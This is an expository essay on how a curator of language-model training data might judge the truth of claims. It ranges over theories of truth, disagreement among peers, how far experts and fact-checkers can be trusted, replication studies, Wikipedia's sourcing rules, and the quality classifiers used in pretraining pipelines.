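Philosophers disagree about what makes a claim true, and their theories suggest different ways of checking one. According to the correspondence theory, which G. E. Moore and Bertrand Russell adopted around 1910, a belief is true if it corresponds to a fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth* (2006) gives the example of the belief that Samuel Ramey sings, which is true because the world contains a fact with the same parts, Ramey and singing. A curator who held this theory would compare every claim with something outside the text, such as a measurement or an archive. This suits claims about boiling water and Truman's motives, but it is less clear what a curator should compare a claim about 0.999… with.

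According to the coherence theory, a belief is true if it belongs to a coherent system of beliefs. Its supporters offer this as an account of what truth is, not merely as a test for it. A curator who used it as a test would accept documents that fit well with the rest of the corpus, and would be highly vulnerable to systematic errors, because false claims can fit together as well as true ones.

Deflationists think there is very little to explain about truth beyond the schema "'P' is true if and only if P". On their view, calling "water boils at 100 °C" true adds nothing to saying that water boils at 100 °C. A deflationist curator would have no general method for checking truth, only the methods that chemists, lawyers and historians already use. They would also have little reason to expect a single "factual accuracy" score to mean the same thing for a chemistry page and a legal one.

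Pluralists observe that each traditional theory of truth is convincing for some subjects and not for others. Correspondence seems right for claims about ladders and ladles but strained for claims about law or comedy. This is called the scope problem. In *A Plurality of Pluralisms* (2013), Wright recalls starting with the loose thought that "maybe truth doesn't always consist in the same kind of thing". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pluralist Theories of Truth* (2012) describes how Wright and Michael Lynch developed it. For Wright, any word that satisfies a few basic principles, including the deflationists' schema, works as a word for truth. In some subjects it also satisfies stronger principles, such as the principle that a claim can be true even if nobody could ever know it. Lynch compares truth to a job that different properties can do in different subjects. Critics reply that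 if truth is the job itself, there is only one kind of truth after all. Wright adds that Lynch must choose some principles to define the job, and has to know what truth is to judge those principles true.

Pluralism fits the six kinds of claim most naturally, because pluralists expect each kind to need its own check. But a deflationist can use the same scheme and attribute the differences to subject matter, so the curator does not need to choose a theory of truth for most claims. The choice matters more for claims about taste, where the theories differ on whether a person who holds a false opinion has done anything wrong.

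### Words that people go on fighting over

The argument about the 2022 recession is largely verbal. Cohnitz and Marques, in *Disagreements*, describe merely verbal disputes as perhaps not disagreements at all. The remedy is to keep both pages and make clear which definition each one uses.

That remedy fails for "democracy", and Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, tried to explain why. People who dispute whether a picture is painted in oils or tempera agree on how to use those words, but people who dispute whether it is a work of art probably don't agree on how to use "work of art". Gallie argued that some words are "essentially contested", meaning that using them properly involves endless argument about their proper use. Such a word must express approval of some achievement. The achievement must have several parts that people can rank differently, and it must be open to unpredictable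 change. Each side must also know that others use the word differently and defend its own use against theirs.

Gallie added two conditions to separate these words from merely confused ones. First, all sides must trace their use to a shared model, which for democracy is a long tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality. Second, their rivalry must plausibly help sustain or develop what the model achieved.

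Democracy can mean mainly that a majority can choose and remove governments, that all citizens have an equal chance of reaching office, or that citizens take a continuous part in political life. Singapore holds regular elections, and the same party has governed since 1959. Whether someone considers it a democracy may depend on whether they care more about voters' ability to remove that party or about how easily its opponents can compete. If a curator picked one definition for the whole corpus, a model trained on it would learn a political position as though it were a fact. It is better to keep the rival uses and check the facts each side cites.

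The curator can still rank a careful essay above a slogan. Gallie thought that argument could never resolve these disputes, but he insisted that some arguments in them are better than others and that a person can change sides for good reasons. The condition about useful rivalry is the weakest part of the scheme. Gallie conceded that it is usually very hard to tell whether competition has helped, and he wondered whether competing claims to the word "democracy" merely inflame existing conflicts. To sort claims, the curator can usually just check whether people go on arguing after everyone has stated their definition.

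### Disagreement without a mistake

In a faultless disagreement, as Kölbel, in *Faultless Disagreement*, defines it, one person believes something, another believes the opposite, and neither has made a mistake. Most people think that this happens with food and art. Kölbel also sets out a short argument that it never does, which we can apply to sushi:

1. If sushi is delicious, the person who denies it believes something untrue.
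2. If sushi is not delicious, the person who affirms it believes something untrue.
3. It is a mistake to believe something untrue.
4. So one of them has made a mistake.

Some philosophers hold that one side of such a dispute is wrong even if nobody can discover which. Hu (2020), in *The epistemic account of faultless disagreement*, defends a milder version, in which one side may have a false belief even though both followed the proper rules for forming beliefs. This describes honest historians who disagree about Truman's motives rather well, but it is less convincing for people who disagree about whether sushi tastes good.

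Others reply that the two people are not disagreeing, since one means "I like sushi" and the other "I don't". Kölbel objects that an opinion and a report of a preference are different claims. Suppose you believe on Monday that Matisse is better than Picasso, and after looking at more paintings you decide on Wednesday that he isn't. You will now think your opinion on Monday was false, but it is still true that you preferred Matisse on Monday.

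Kölbel revises the third step, so that it is a mistake only to believe something untrue from one's own perspective. Wright (2021), in *Alethic pluralism, deflationism, and faultless disagreement*, agrees with Paul Boghossian and Mark Richard that relativism of this general kind doesn't remove the fault. If I think sushi is delicious and you think it isn't, then from my perspective you believe something false, and I must still regard you as mistaken. Wright turns instead to pluralism about truth. In his view, calling an opinion about taste false only registers disagreement with it, whereas a false statement about the number of chairs in a room involves a real failure.

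The useful part of this debate for a curator is Kölbel's way of telling the two cases apart. Nobody can correctly deny that there are 25 chairs in a room that contains 25, but teachers let a child find chocolate ice cream delicious even if they dislike it themselves. Neither a fact-check nor a majority vote should settle questions on which we teach people that they may differ. The Matisse example is also a reason not to rewrite "the sushi is delicious" as "the reviewer likes sushi". Recording that the reviewer called the sushi delicious preserves the original opinion. Even so, Wright notes that we discount reactions to food from someone whose mouth still tastes of strong toothpaste, and a curator can likewise discount a restaurant review by someone who never ate there.

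People disagree about whether the moral claim about Truman belongs in the same category as the claim about sushi. Kölbel names moral value as a candidate for faultless disagreement, while Wright observes that ordinary people lean strongly towards thinking that morality is objective. A curator can present the claim as contested whichever view is right. But if morality is objective, wide agreement among people who have thought carefully is some evidence of the right answer, and otherwise it is mainly evidence of what those people value.

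### When equally informed people disagree

When the evidence on a question is incomplete, the question still has a right answer, but competent people can miss it. Kelly calls two people "epistemic peers" on a question if they know the evidence and arguments equally well and are equally intelligent, thoughtful and free from bias. Philosophers disagree about what peers should do when they reach opposite conclusions.

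Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines two friends who often split restaurant bills in their heads and have been right equally often. One evening, one calculates a share of $43 and the other $45. Christensen thinks each should regard the two answers as about equally likely, which is known as the conciliatory view. Its defenders add that a person who always favoured their own answer would gradually conclude, from the disagreements alone, that they were the better calculator, which is absurd.

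Kelly (2006) defends the steadfast view, which holds that once you have examined the evidence thoroughly, a peer's disagreement alone does not make your belief less reasonable, and keeping it may be the only reasonable response. Kelly argues partly that the number of people on each side can be an accident. Kelly imagines two worlds with exactly the same arguments about a puzzle. In one, opinion is evenly divided, and in the other everyone happens to favour the same side. Kelly thinks a student who has studied the arguments should be equally confident in both worlds. Christensen answers with a larger dinner party, arguing that if 17 expert calculators all got $45, it would be grossly irrational to stay as sure as before of $43, even if $43 were right. Christensen accepts that people who listen to their peers will sometimes give up a correct belief. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*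 (2011), Kelly proposes a "total evidence view", on which both the original evidence and the opinions of peers count.

Suppose a curator removes claims that are at least 90% likely to be false, and has 4,000 pages that state as fact that a daily glass of wine protects the heart. Two doctors with equally good records read the same studies. One puts the chance that the claim is false at 95%, the other at 45%. If the curator gives the two estimates equal weight, the average is 70%, so the curator keeps the pages and marks the claim as contested. On Kelly's earlier view, the right decision depends on which doctor read the studies correctly, and if the first doctor did, the curator should remove the pages. That may well be so, but the curator could act on it only by reading the studies too, and that reading would be just a third opinion.

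The conciliatory view is also a better policy for large numbers of claims. Suppose two reviewers answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will agree on 68% of the questions and be right on 94% of those (0.64 ÷ 0.68). When they disagree, each is right half the time, so always following the same reviewer is no better than tossing a coin. If both learned their subject from the same faulty textbook, their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right.

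The steadfast side is right, though, that averaging discards reasons. One doctor may have noticed that the non-drinkers in some studies included people who gave up alcohol because they were ill. The other doctor can check this and may change their mind. So it makes sense to collect the reviewers' judgements separately, let them exchange reasons, and then ask again. If they still differ, the curator should record the range of opinion as well as the average. Kelly doubts that a body of evidence always supports exactly one level of confidence. If Kelly is right, both doctors may be reasonable.

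Elga (2010) points out in *How to disagree about how to disagree* that the conciliatory view can advise its followers to move away from it, because informed people disagree about that view too. He proposes being conciliatory about many other matters but not about how to handle disagreement. A rule for marking claims as contested needs the same exemption. Some reviewers will object to the rule, and the curator should revise it openly if their objections are good, but should not let each reviewer apply a different rule.

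### Loud dissent and correct minorities

If a claim counts as contested whenever informed people disagree about it, anyone who dislikes a finding can try to create that disagreement. American tobacco companies did so from the 1950s onwards, paying for research and publicity that presented the link between smoking and lung cancer as an open question. Gallie describes an imaginary sport with no referees and no points, in which every team's supporters call it "the champions" and the largest and loudest group in effect awards the title. A curator who measures disagreement by counting pages similarly lets the largest and loudest groups decide which claims count as contested.

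Only some dissent is evidence. Kelly's definition of a peer requires knowledge of the evidence and freedom from bias, so a dissenter paid to reach a particular conclusion should count for less, though the payment doesn't prove them wrong. Dissenters also need to have reached their views independently. Christensen's 17 diners are persuasive if each of them did the sum, but if 16 copied the other's figure, they count as one opinion. Likewise, a thousand pages that repeat a press release add at most one dissenter.

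A curator can abuse these conditions too. People who disagree with us about one question often disagree about related ones, which makes them look unreliable to us. A curator could exclude them until the remaining "informed people" agreed on everything. One safeguard is to set the qualifications for reviewers before learning what each candidate thinks.

A curator may also make the opposite mistake, calling a claim settled and removing a minority view that is right. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents move, and most geologists rejected the idea until the 1960s, partly because his explanation of what moved them was wrong. If a curator in 1930 had removed everything that most geologists rejected, a model trained on the result would have learned that continents stay put, without seeing any argument that they move.

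Sorting claims by how they could be settled offers some protection against both mistaken consensus and manufactured doubt. In 1930 nobody could measure whether continents moved, so continental drift belonged with the claims that have incomplete evidence, however confident the majority was. By the 1960s, many separate studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and a well-funded campaign to cast doubt on the link did not change their findings. The protection is only partial, because experts can also be wrong about whether a method works.

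A claim can also move from one kind to another, so the curator should record when and why they assigned it. A doctor who wrote in 1940 that nobody had shown that smoking causes lung cancer was fairly describing what most doctors knew, but the same sentence was false in a pamphlet from 1970.

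## Choosing which authorities to trust

A curator may know what evidence would settle a claim but be unable to get it. A controlled trial could show whether a drug works, but nobody can run one for every drug that a corpus mentions. For most claims, the curator has to rely on other people's judgment and needs good reasons for choosing whom to trust.

### Five kinds of evidence about experts

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can choose between two experts who contradict each other. He defines an expert, roughly, as someone who knows many more truths about a subject than most people do and can use them to answer new questions. A curator is a novice in nearly every subject the corpus covers. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice might have: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and track records.

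A novice usually can't tell whether an expert's technical premises are true. But if one expert rebuts every point the other makes and gets no rebuttals in return, Goldman takes that as some evidence of greater expertise. He adds that well-coached speakers can give the same impression. This evidence is more useful in a public debate than on the web, where most pages never reply to their critics. A language model could compare the arguments on a million pages, but if it learned the subject from similar pages, it isn't an independent judge of them.

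Credentials are the easiest evidence to use at scale, because a program can look up an author's position or a journal's publisher. They show that established members of a field think someone has mastered its methods and accepts its basic claims, so they are only as reliable as the field. A diploma in astrology, for example, shows only that its holder knows astrology. Goldman mentions the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that mental health professionals' expertise was very doubtful despite their many credentials.

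Evidence about interests is also fairly easy to collect, since many journals print funding statements. Goldman cites a 1999 study of economic analyses of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the analyses sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of that gap may exist because companies pay for analyses of drugs that already look promising. A bias shared by a whole field is much harder for an outsider to detect.

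Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. In 2001, only specialists could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but on that day anyone in the city will be able to check. People who see many such predictions come true have good reason to trust astronomers without learning any astronomy. A curator can similarly compare a sample of a newspaper's old reports with what later became known. This doesn't work for questions that never get a clear answer, such as what Truman's motives were.

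Features that are easier to count than a track record may not show how accurate an authority is. *FACTors* (Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates a credibility score for fact-checking organisations that rewards years of activity, number of articles and average article length, among other things, and penalises political slant. The paper presents the score only as an example, and none of the score's components measures whether the verdicts were right.

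Mizrahi's more basic objection, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, is that experts are vulnerable to much the same cognitive biases as novices, so their opinions are weaker evidence than people assume. A good track record answers this objection. Astronomers, for example, predict eclipses accurately despite any biases they have. In fields where nobody can compile such a record, the objection is stronger, and the curator should rely less on experts' unsupported judgement.

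### When agreement is strong evidence

Agreement is easy to count but hard to interpret. Goldman analyses it with Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. Suppose that an expert *X* believes a claim *H*. The strength of that evidence is the ratio

P(*X* believes *H* | *H* is true) / P(*X* believes *H* | *H* is false).

If a second expert *Y* also believes *H*, we multiply this by

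P(*Y* believes *H* | *X* does, *H* is true) / P(*Y* believes *H* | *X* does, *H* is false).

If *Y* copies everything *X* believes, the second ratio is 1 and *Y* adds nothing. The same is true if *Y* follows *X* only 40% of the time but is no more likely to do so when *X* is right than when *X* is wrong. *Y*'s agreement adds evidence only if *Y* had some chance of noticing a mistake that *X* missed.

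Suppose that each expert accepts 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, and that a claim initially seems as likely to be true as false. One expert's support raises its probability to 80%. Five independent experts raise it to 99.9%, but if four of them copied the fifth, it stays at 80%. A small group can therefore outweigh a large one. If two independent experts accept a claim and ten others reject it, but nine of the ten copied the tenth, the claim is 80% likely to be true.

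Copying between sources can be hard to see. In 2008 an American student jokingly added to the Wikipedia article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, that the animal was also known as the Brazilian aardvark. Newspapers and a university press book later used the name, and Wikipedia editors could then cite a newspaper for it. Anyone counting publications would have seen a growing consensus, even though every use of the name came from the same joke.

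Experts can also make the same mistake without copying each other. Ten companies that each pay for a study of their own product may get ten favourable results, because the researchers all have similar reasons to please their sponsors. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that we should assume experts are independent until we have evidence that they aren't. Goldman replied that people in the same field are very often influenced by the same third parties. Goldman's assumption is safer for a web corpus, where text is easy to copy. The curator should trace reports back to their original data or witness where possible, and count each origin once. The same precaution applies to algorithms that estimate how reliable sources are from how much they agree.

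### How often published findings hold up

Journals are among the most respected authorities, but in 2005 the epidemiologist John Ioannidis argued in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* that they deserve less trust than they get. The argument starts with how many of the ideas that researchers test are true. If that share is π, studies detect a real effect with probability *w*, and they wrongly report an effect for a false idea with probability α, then the share of reported findings that are true is

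π*w* / [π*w* + (1 − π)α].

Suppose researchers test 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are true, and use the customary 5% significance threshold. Large studies that detect 80% of real effects will report 80 true findings and 45 false ones, so 64% of their findings are true. Small studies that detect only 20% will report 20 true findings and 45 false ones, so only 31% are true. Ioannidis added a term for bias, which lowers both percentages.

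The statisticians Steven Goodman and Sander Greenland replied in 2007 that Ioannidis had treated strong and barely significant results alike and had assumed the amount of bias rather than measuring it, so his conclusion followed largely from his assumptions. In 2014 Leah Jager and Jeffrey Leek used the statistical results in the abstracts of leading medical journals to estimate that about 14% of the reported findings were false. Ioannidis objected that results in abstracts are a selected and unreliable sample.

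Repeating studies is a more direct way to check their results. The New York Times (2026) reports that a project led by the psychologist Brian Nosek, published in 2015, repeated the studies in 100 psychology papers and matched the original results 39% of the time. In a later project on 50 cancer biology experiments, fewer than half of the results were reproduced.

The largest recent replication effort, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026), tested 274 claims from 164 papers in business, economics, education, political science, psychology and sociology, published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. Other researchers reviewed the plans in advance, and most of the new studies were large enough that they would almost certainly detect an effect of the original size. The new result was statistically significant in the same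 direction as the original for 49.3% of the papers, not significant for 40.4%, and significant in the opposite direction for 9.7%. The median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 to 0.10. Replication rates ranged from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education, but with only 24 and 13 papers in those fields, the difference could easily be chance.

These figures show that a single positive result in these fields is weak support for a general claim about people, but not that half of the findings are false. A replication can miss a real effect or test slightly different conditions. It can also succeed because it repeats a flaw in the original design. Tyner and colleagues compared 13 ways of defining success, which gave replication rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. They also selected only positive findings, which tend to overstate effects.

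A paper that fails to replicate may still be an accurate account of what its authors did and measured. The curator therefore has little reason to delete it, but should be wary of a news report or textbook that presents its main result as fact. Reviews that combine many studies are usually better authorities, though they can miss unpublished studies. In a sample of 200 papers, Tyner and colleagues found that about 90% of the reported results were significant, which suggests that many negative results are never published.

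### How far fact-checkers agree

Fact-checkers are journalists who investigate public claims and publish verdicts on them. The political scientists Joseph Uscinski and Ryden Butler argued in 2013 that fact-checkers' methods were unsound because they choose claims without proper sampling, treat ambiguous statements as though they had one clear meaning, and rule on predictions that nobody can yet check. The communication researcher Michelle Amazeen answered that different fact-checkers usually reach the same verdict on the same claim. This agreement is evidence that the verdicts aren't arbitrary, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that all fact-checkers share a faulty method.

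*Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) compared PolitiFact with *The Washington Post*'s Fact Checker and found that only about one statement in ten had a verdict from both. In an earlier draft, whose abstract Marginal Revolution (2017) reprinted, the Cohen's kappa for their agreement was 0.52. Kappa is 0 when two raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. This correction for chance matters because fact-checkers call most claims false. Two fact-checkers who each rated 80% of claims false at random would agree 68% of the time.

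*“Fact-checking” fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) found only one real contradiction among 749 matched claims that Snopes and PolitiFact had both checked. The ratings were identical for 521 of them. After reading the other 228 cases, the researchers attributed 98 to different rating scales, 59 to a difference in focus, 57 to claims that were similar but not the same, and most of the rest to timing. For example, Snopes rated the claim that members of Congress had voted themselves a 21% pay rise "False", while PolitiFact rated a similar claim "Mostly False" because office budgets had risen. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) found no disagreement between *The Washington Post* and PolitiFact on whether statements by Donald Trump were basically true or false, though they differed on how deceptive some were.

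People agree much less when they can't choose the claims. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) describes a study in which three professional fact-checkers rated 188 social media posts and agreed 59.3% of the time. *NewsBench* (2026) reports that agreement among experts checking claims in AI-written news was only 0.39 on a scale similar to kappa. One difficult claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy problem, and experts could reasonably differ on how many statements would support "most". In *Decide less, communicate more* (2025), five medical experts checked each of five claims against the same research abstracts, and their agreement remained low even after several revisions to the instructions.

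| Comparison | Claims | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact and *The Washington Post* (Lim) | 77 | 49 verdicts matched (64%) |
| Five Brazilian organisations, 2022 election | 142 | 97 verdicts matched (68%) |
| Snopes and PolitiFact (Lee and colleagues) | 749 | 521 ratings matched (70%); one real contradiction |
| Three hired fact-checkers (reported by Wack and Warren) | 188 | 59.3% |

The figures for Lim's and the Brazilian comparisons come from Altuncu and colleagues. The most likely explanation for the whole pattern is that fact-checkers prefer claims that look both doubtful and checkable, which are easier to agree on. A curator can put considerable trust in a clear verdict of "false", but should treat "half true" and "mostly false" as much less precise.

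### How little fact-checks cover

Many fact-checkers tag their articles with ClaimReview, a standard format that records the claim, its source and the verdict. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) collected 251,326 unique claims from the ClaimReview archive up to August 2025. The Olmo 3 pool contains about 39,000 web documents for each of those claims. Even if every claim appeared in 1,000 different documents, the fact-checks would apply to less than 3% of the pool.

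The archive isn't growing fast enough to change this. *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) counts 437 active fact-checking projects worldwide, after 10 opened and more than 30 closed in 2025. Coverage has large gaps even on well-funded topics. During the 2022 American election campaign, local fact-checkers examined more than 1,300 claims, but thousands more went unchecked, according to the Duke Reporters’ Lab's *Vast gaps in fact-checking across the U.S. allow politicians to elude scrutiny*.

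Fact-checks are also a poor guide to what is true, because few of them cover true claims. Guo and colleagues report that more than 75% of the verdicts in the archive are "false" or "misleading". PolitiFact gives a "true" or "mostly true" verdict in only about 11% of its articles, and Snopes in about 29%. Wack and Warren studied posts on X that users had asked Grok, the site's AI assistant, to check. Of the 19,042 posts that received a clear verdict, Grok rated 51.4% true. If Grok was roughly right, people often doubt accurate statements, and fact-checkers seldom publish articles confirming them.

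A program can also match a document to the wrong fact-check. *Are Fact-Checking Tools Helpful?* (2024) gives the example of a search for the claim that Queen Elizabeth II had caught the coronavirus, which might return a verdict on the claim that a vaccine had killed her. A program that applied the vaccine verdict to the coronavirus claim would mark a true report as false. The fact-check archive is probably more useful for testing sources. If a source keeps repeating claims after several fact-checkers have refuted them, that is evidence against its unchecked claims too.

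### Wikipedia's rules for disputed matters

Wikipedia's volunteer editors, most of whom are not experts, have spent more than 20 years working out what to write when people disagree. Their rules are a tested procedure that a curator can borrow from.

The verifiability rule requires that readers can check an article's content against a reliable published source. An editor's own knowledge doesn't count, even if it is correct. Anyone who adds a disputed statement has to supply the source. For medical claims, editors prefer reviews and official guidelines to single studies, which makes sense given the replication results.

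The neutral point of view rule requires editors to describe disputes without taking part in them. They should state uncontested facts plainly and attribute opinions to the people who hold them. They should not present a seriously contested claim as a fact, or a fact as merely someone's opinion, as in "Some scientists believe that the Earth is round."

Under Wikipedia's due weight policy, editors decide how much space to give a view based on its prominence in reliable sources, not its popularity among the public or among themselves. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, suggested a rough test in 2003. A majority view should be easy to find in standard reference works, and a significant minority view should have prominent supporters whom an editor can name. A view with neither usually doesn't belong in the main article. A 1930 encyclopedia following this rule would have described continental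 drift as a minority view but still explained Wegener's case.

Wikipedia editors also keep a list of sources that they have repeatedly argued about. Its main grades run from "generally reliable" through "no consensus" and "generally unreliable" to "deprecated", which means that editors should hardly ever cite the source. They deprecated the *Daily Mail*, a British newspaper, in 2017. One publisher can have several grades. For example, editors trust articles by *Forbes* staff much more than those by its outside contributors. A curator who graded whole websites would miss that difference.

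In the best-known test of Wikipedia's accuracy, the journal *Nature* asked experts in 2005 to review 42 pairs of science articles without telling them which came from Wikipedia and which from *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. They found four serious errors in each encyclopedia, and 162 smaller errors, omissions or misleading statements in Wikipedia against 123 in *Britannica*. *Britannica* replied that many of the alleged errors were not errors and that some of the reviewed text was not from its encyclopedia. *Nature* stood by the results. The test is now old, and because it covered only science, it provides little evidence about Wikipedia's accuracy on politics or biography.

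In 2018 the economists Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu compared nearly 4,000 pairs of Wikipedia and *Britannica* articles on American politics, counting phrases that Democrats or Republicans in Congress use more often. Wikipedia leaned further towards the Democrats than *Britannica* did, but the gap was smaller for articles that editors had revised many times. In 2024 the researcher David Rozado found that Wikipedia tended to describe right-wing public figures more negatively than left-wing ones. Neither method can distinguish slanted writing from accurate reporting of different facts, but together the results make it hard to claim that Wikipedia has no slant.

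Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia, criticizes its source grades and wants editors to abolish source blacklists and allow competing articles on the same subject. Elon Musk's company xAI launched a rival encyclopedia, Grokipedia, partly in response to similar complaints. Wikipedia's defenders reply that editors grade sources by their record of errors and corrections, and that giving every view equal space would misrepresent the evidence.

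Sanger's objection has some force because due weight depends on the source list. Suppose ten outlets support one view and six support another. If editors downgrade five of the six, the second view's share falls from 38% to 9%, even if no one has answered its arguments. This is fair if the five outlets have a record of inventing stories, but circular if editors downgraded them for holding that view. A curator can reduce the risk of circularity by grading sources on their settled claims, such as dates, quotations and published statistics, before considering their positions on contested ones.

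The procedure also needs many editors who disagree with one another. An investigation for the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, concluded in 2021 that a small group had controlled the Croatian edition for years and filled it with nationalist distortions of history. The Croatian edition had the same basic rules as the English one. Automated text is a newer threat. Bill Adair of the Duke Reporters' Lab reported that in March 2026 editors of the English edition banned content generated by language models from all articles.

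### Authorities by domain

No single ranking of authorities works for every subject, so a curator needs a separate ranking for each kind of question. In law, an authority sometimes makes a claim true, as when a legislature or constitution sets the voting age at 18. On other subjects, an authority only describes the world and can be wrong.

| Domain | Authority to prefer | Known failure |
|---|---|---|
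| Laws and public offices | The statute, court record or official register | Goes out of date, and applies only in one place |
| Physical measurements | Reference tables from measurement institutes | Copies often omit the conditions, such as air pressure |
| Astronomy and weather | Forecasters with a public record of results | A good record in one subject says little about another |
| Medicine | Reviews that combine many trials | They inherit sponsors' bias and miss unpublished studies |
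| Social and behavioural science | Findings that independent teams have repeated | Repeated studies can share a design flaw; many single findings don't replicate |
| History | Archives, and specialists who cite them | The deciding record may never have existed |
| Political claims and rumours | Several fact-checkers with a clear verdict | They cover few claims and seldom confirm true ones |
| General reference | Heavily revised Wikipedia articles | Slant through the choice of sources, circular citation, and weak editions in some languages |
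| Local and obscure subjects | The earliest identifiable witness or document | Often there is only one, and nobody has checked it |

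## Scoring and filtering documents

Developers cannot look up the right authority for each of ten billion web pages, so most use a quality classifier to choose which pages to keep. The classifier learns from examples that a person or a larger model has marked as good or bad, and gives high scores to pages that resemble the good ones. Whether it favours true pages therefore depends on the criteria used to mark the examples. In the best-known pipelines, the good examples were instructive pages or helpful answers, and accuracy counted only to the extent that it correlated with those qualities.

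### What three pipelines reward

FineWeb-Edu is the part of the FineWeb corpus that its developers judged most educational. *The FineWeb Datasets* explains that they used a large Meta model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, to score 460,000 random web pages from 0 to 5 for educational quality. They then trained a small model on 410,000 of those scores, used it to score the whole 15-trillion-token corpus, and kept the pages that scored at least 3, which left 1.3 trillion tokens. *EngGPT2* (2026), a paper on a model trained partly on this text, reports that the filtering removed about 92% of the original corpus.

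The developers tested the small model on the other 50,000 pages and got an F1 score of 82%, which combines precision (how many of the selected pages deserved selection) with recall (how many deserving pages the model selected). A page counted as deserving if Llama had given it 3 or more, so the score measures how well the small model reproduced the larger one's ratings. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the filtered corpus, FineWeb-Edu, matched the final score of a rival corpus with almost ten times fewer tokens. However, the filter can still select a clear, well-organised lesson that teaches something false.

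*DataComp-LM* (2024), or DCLM, trained its classifier on good examples from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of AI-generated instructions and answers, and "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The developers paired each Reddit question with its highest-scoring answer if the answer scored at least 5 and the question had at least three comments. They used random web pages as bad examples. The classifier's only inputs are single words and pairs of neighbouring words. According to *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), the developers kept the top 10% of the documents that remained after deduplication and simpler filters.

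Forum users probably vote down some wrong answers, so the votes contain a little information about truth, but the classifier mostly learns what an answer looks like. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes the good examples as mostly instructions, questions and answers rather than encyclopedic or book-style prose. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) examines documents that received surprising scores from a classifier built the same way, and suggests that the classifier may have learned to treat news articles as low quality because of their format. This is a concern for curators because news archives hold corrections, as well as many of the dates and names that other pages get wrong.

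Reflection's pipeline, which the *Beam Model Technical Report* documents, is more elaborate. The developers first separated mathematics, code and science from general English text, because the usual rules about symbols, repetition and line length would have removed 80–88% of the technical text they eventually kept. They then searched for rules that raised the average score from an AI judge while removing as little text as possible. Finally, they had an AI judge label several hundred thousand documents as good or bad and trained a small classifier on the labels. For general English text, the numbers ran as follows:

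| Stage | Tokens left (trillions) | Removed at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Before removal of near-copies | 100.8 | – |
| After removal of near-copies | 47.0 | 53.4% |
| After simple rules | 14.9 | 68.3% |
| After the quality classifier | 6.7 | 55.0% |

The rules and the classifier together removed about 86% of the text left after deduplication. Reflection judged the classifier mainly by training models on the text it favoured and measuring how well they predicted other web pages. By that measure, training on text chosen by DCLM's classifier would have needed about 1.35 times as much computation for the same result. Predicting web pages well is a sensible goal for a general-purpose model, but it includes predicting the superstitions that some pages contain.

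### The same facts in a better style

If a classifier measured truth, rewording a page without changing its content would not change its score. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) tested this in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* by having a language model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia articles, with instructions to change only the presentation. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, with increases in all 26 subject areas, and about 6% of the pages rose above the threshold. Two similar classifiers from Nvidia behaved the same way. The figures are approximate because some of the rewrites probably did alter the content, but it is hard to see how rewriting could have made so many pages more accurate.

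Part of the problem comes from the large model that supplied the scores. Master's students who rated 100 pages by the same instructions scored them 0.77 points lower on average than the model did. The researchers had picked pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pages.

Anyone who wants to plant false text can exploit this weakness with an ordinary chatbot. An article about a fake cure is more likely to enter the corpus if its author asks the chatbot for a neutral tone, section headings and a definition in the first sentence.

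Classifiers also disagree about which pages are good. Reflection's developers assembled a small set of difficult pages with clear labels, including well-written pages on taboo subjects, and checked how often each classifier ranked a good page above a bad one. DCLM's classifier did so 65% of the time, FineWeb-Edu's 52%, and Reflection's own 91%, where chance would give 50%. Because the company chose both the test pages and the meaning of "good", this is weak evidence that its classifier is better in general. The results more strongly suggest that there is no single definition of "quality" for a curator to adopt.

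Quality also means different things in different subjects. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Signal Live?*, filtered French medical web pages to train models that analyse medical text. Of the three kinds of filter they tested, educational quality helped least. The density of medical terms, meaning the share of a page's characters that belong to names of diseases, drugs and the like, helped most. Combining it with educational quality worked best. Neither measures accuracy, since a page that sells a useless supplement can be full of medical terms and easy to learn from.

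### Labels for correctness and accuracy

A few pipelines try to score something close to truth. Essential-Web, a public corpus of 23.6 billion documents, gives each one a label for "technical correctness". The five levels run from "technically flawed", for significant errors that undermine the content, to "exceptionally correct", for flawless technical content such as formal proofs. There is also a label for documents with too little context to judge. The developers had Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct label 104.6 million documents, then trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on a sample of those labels and used it to label the whole corpus.

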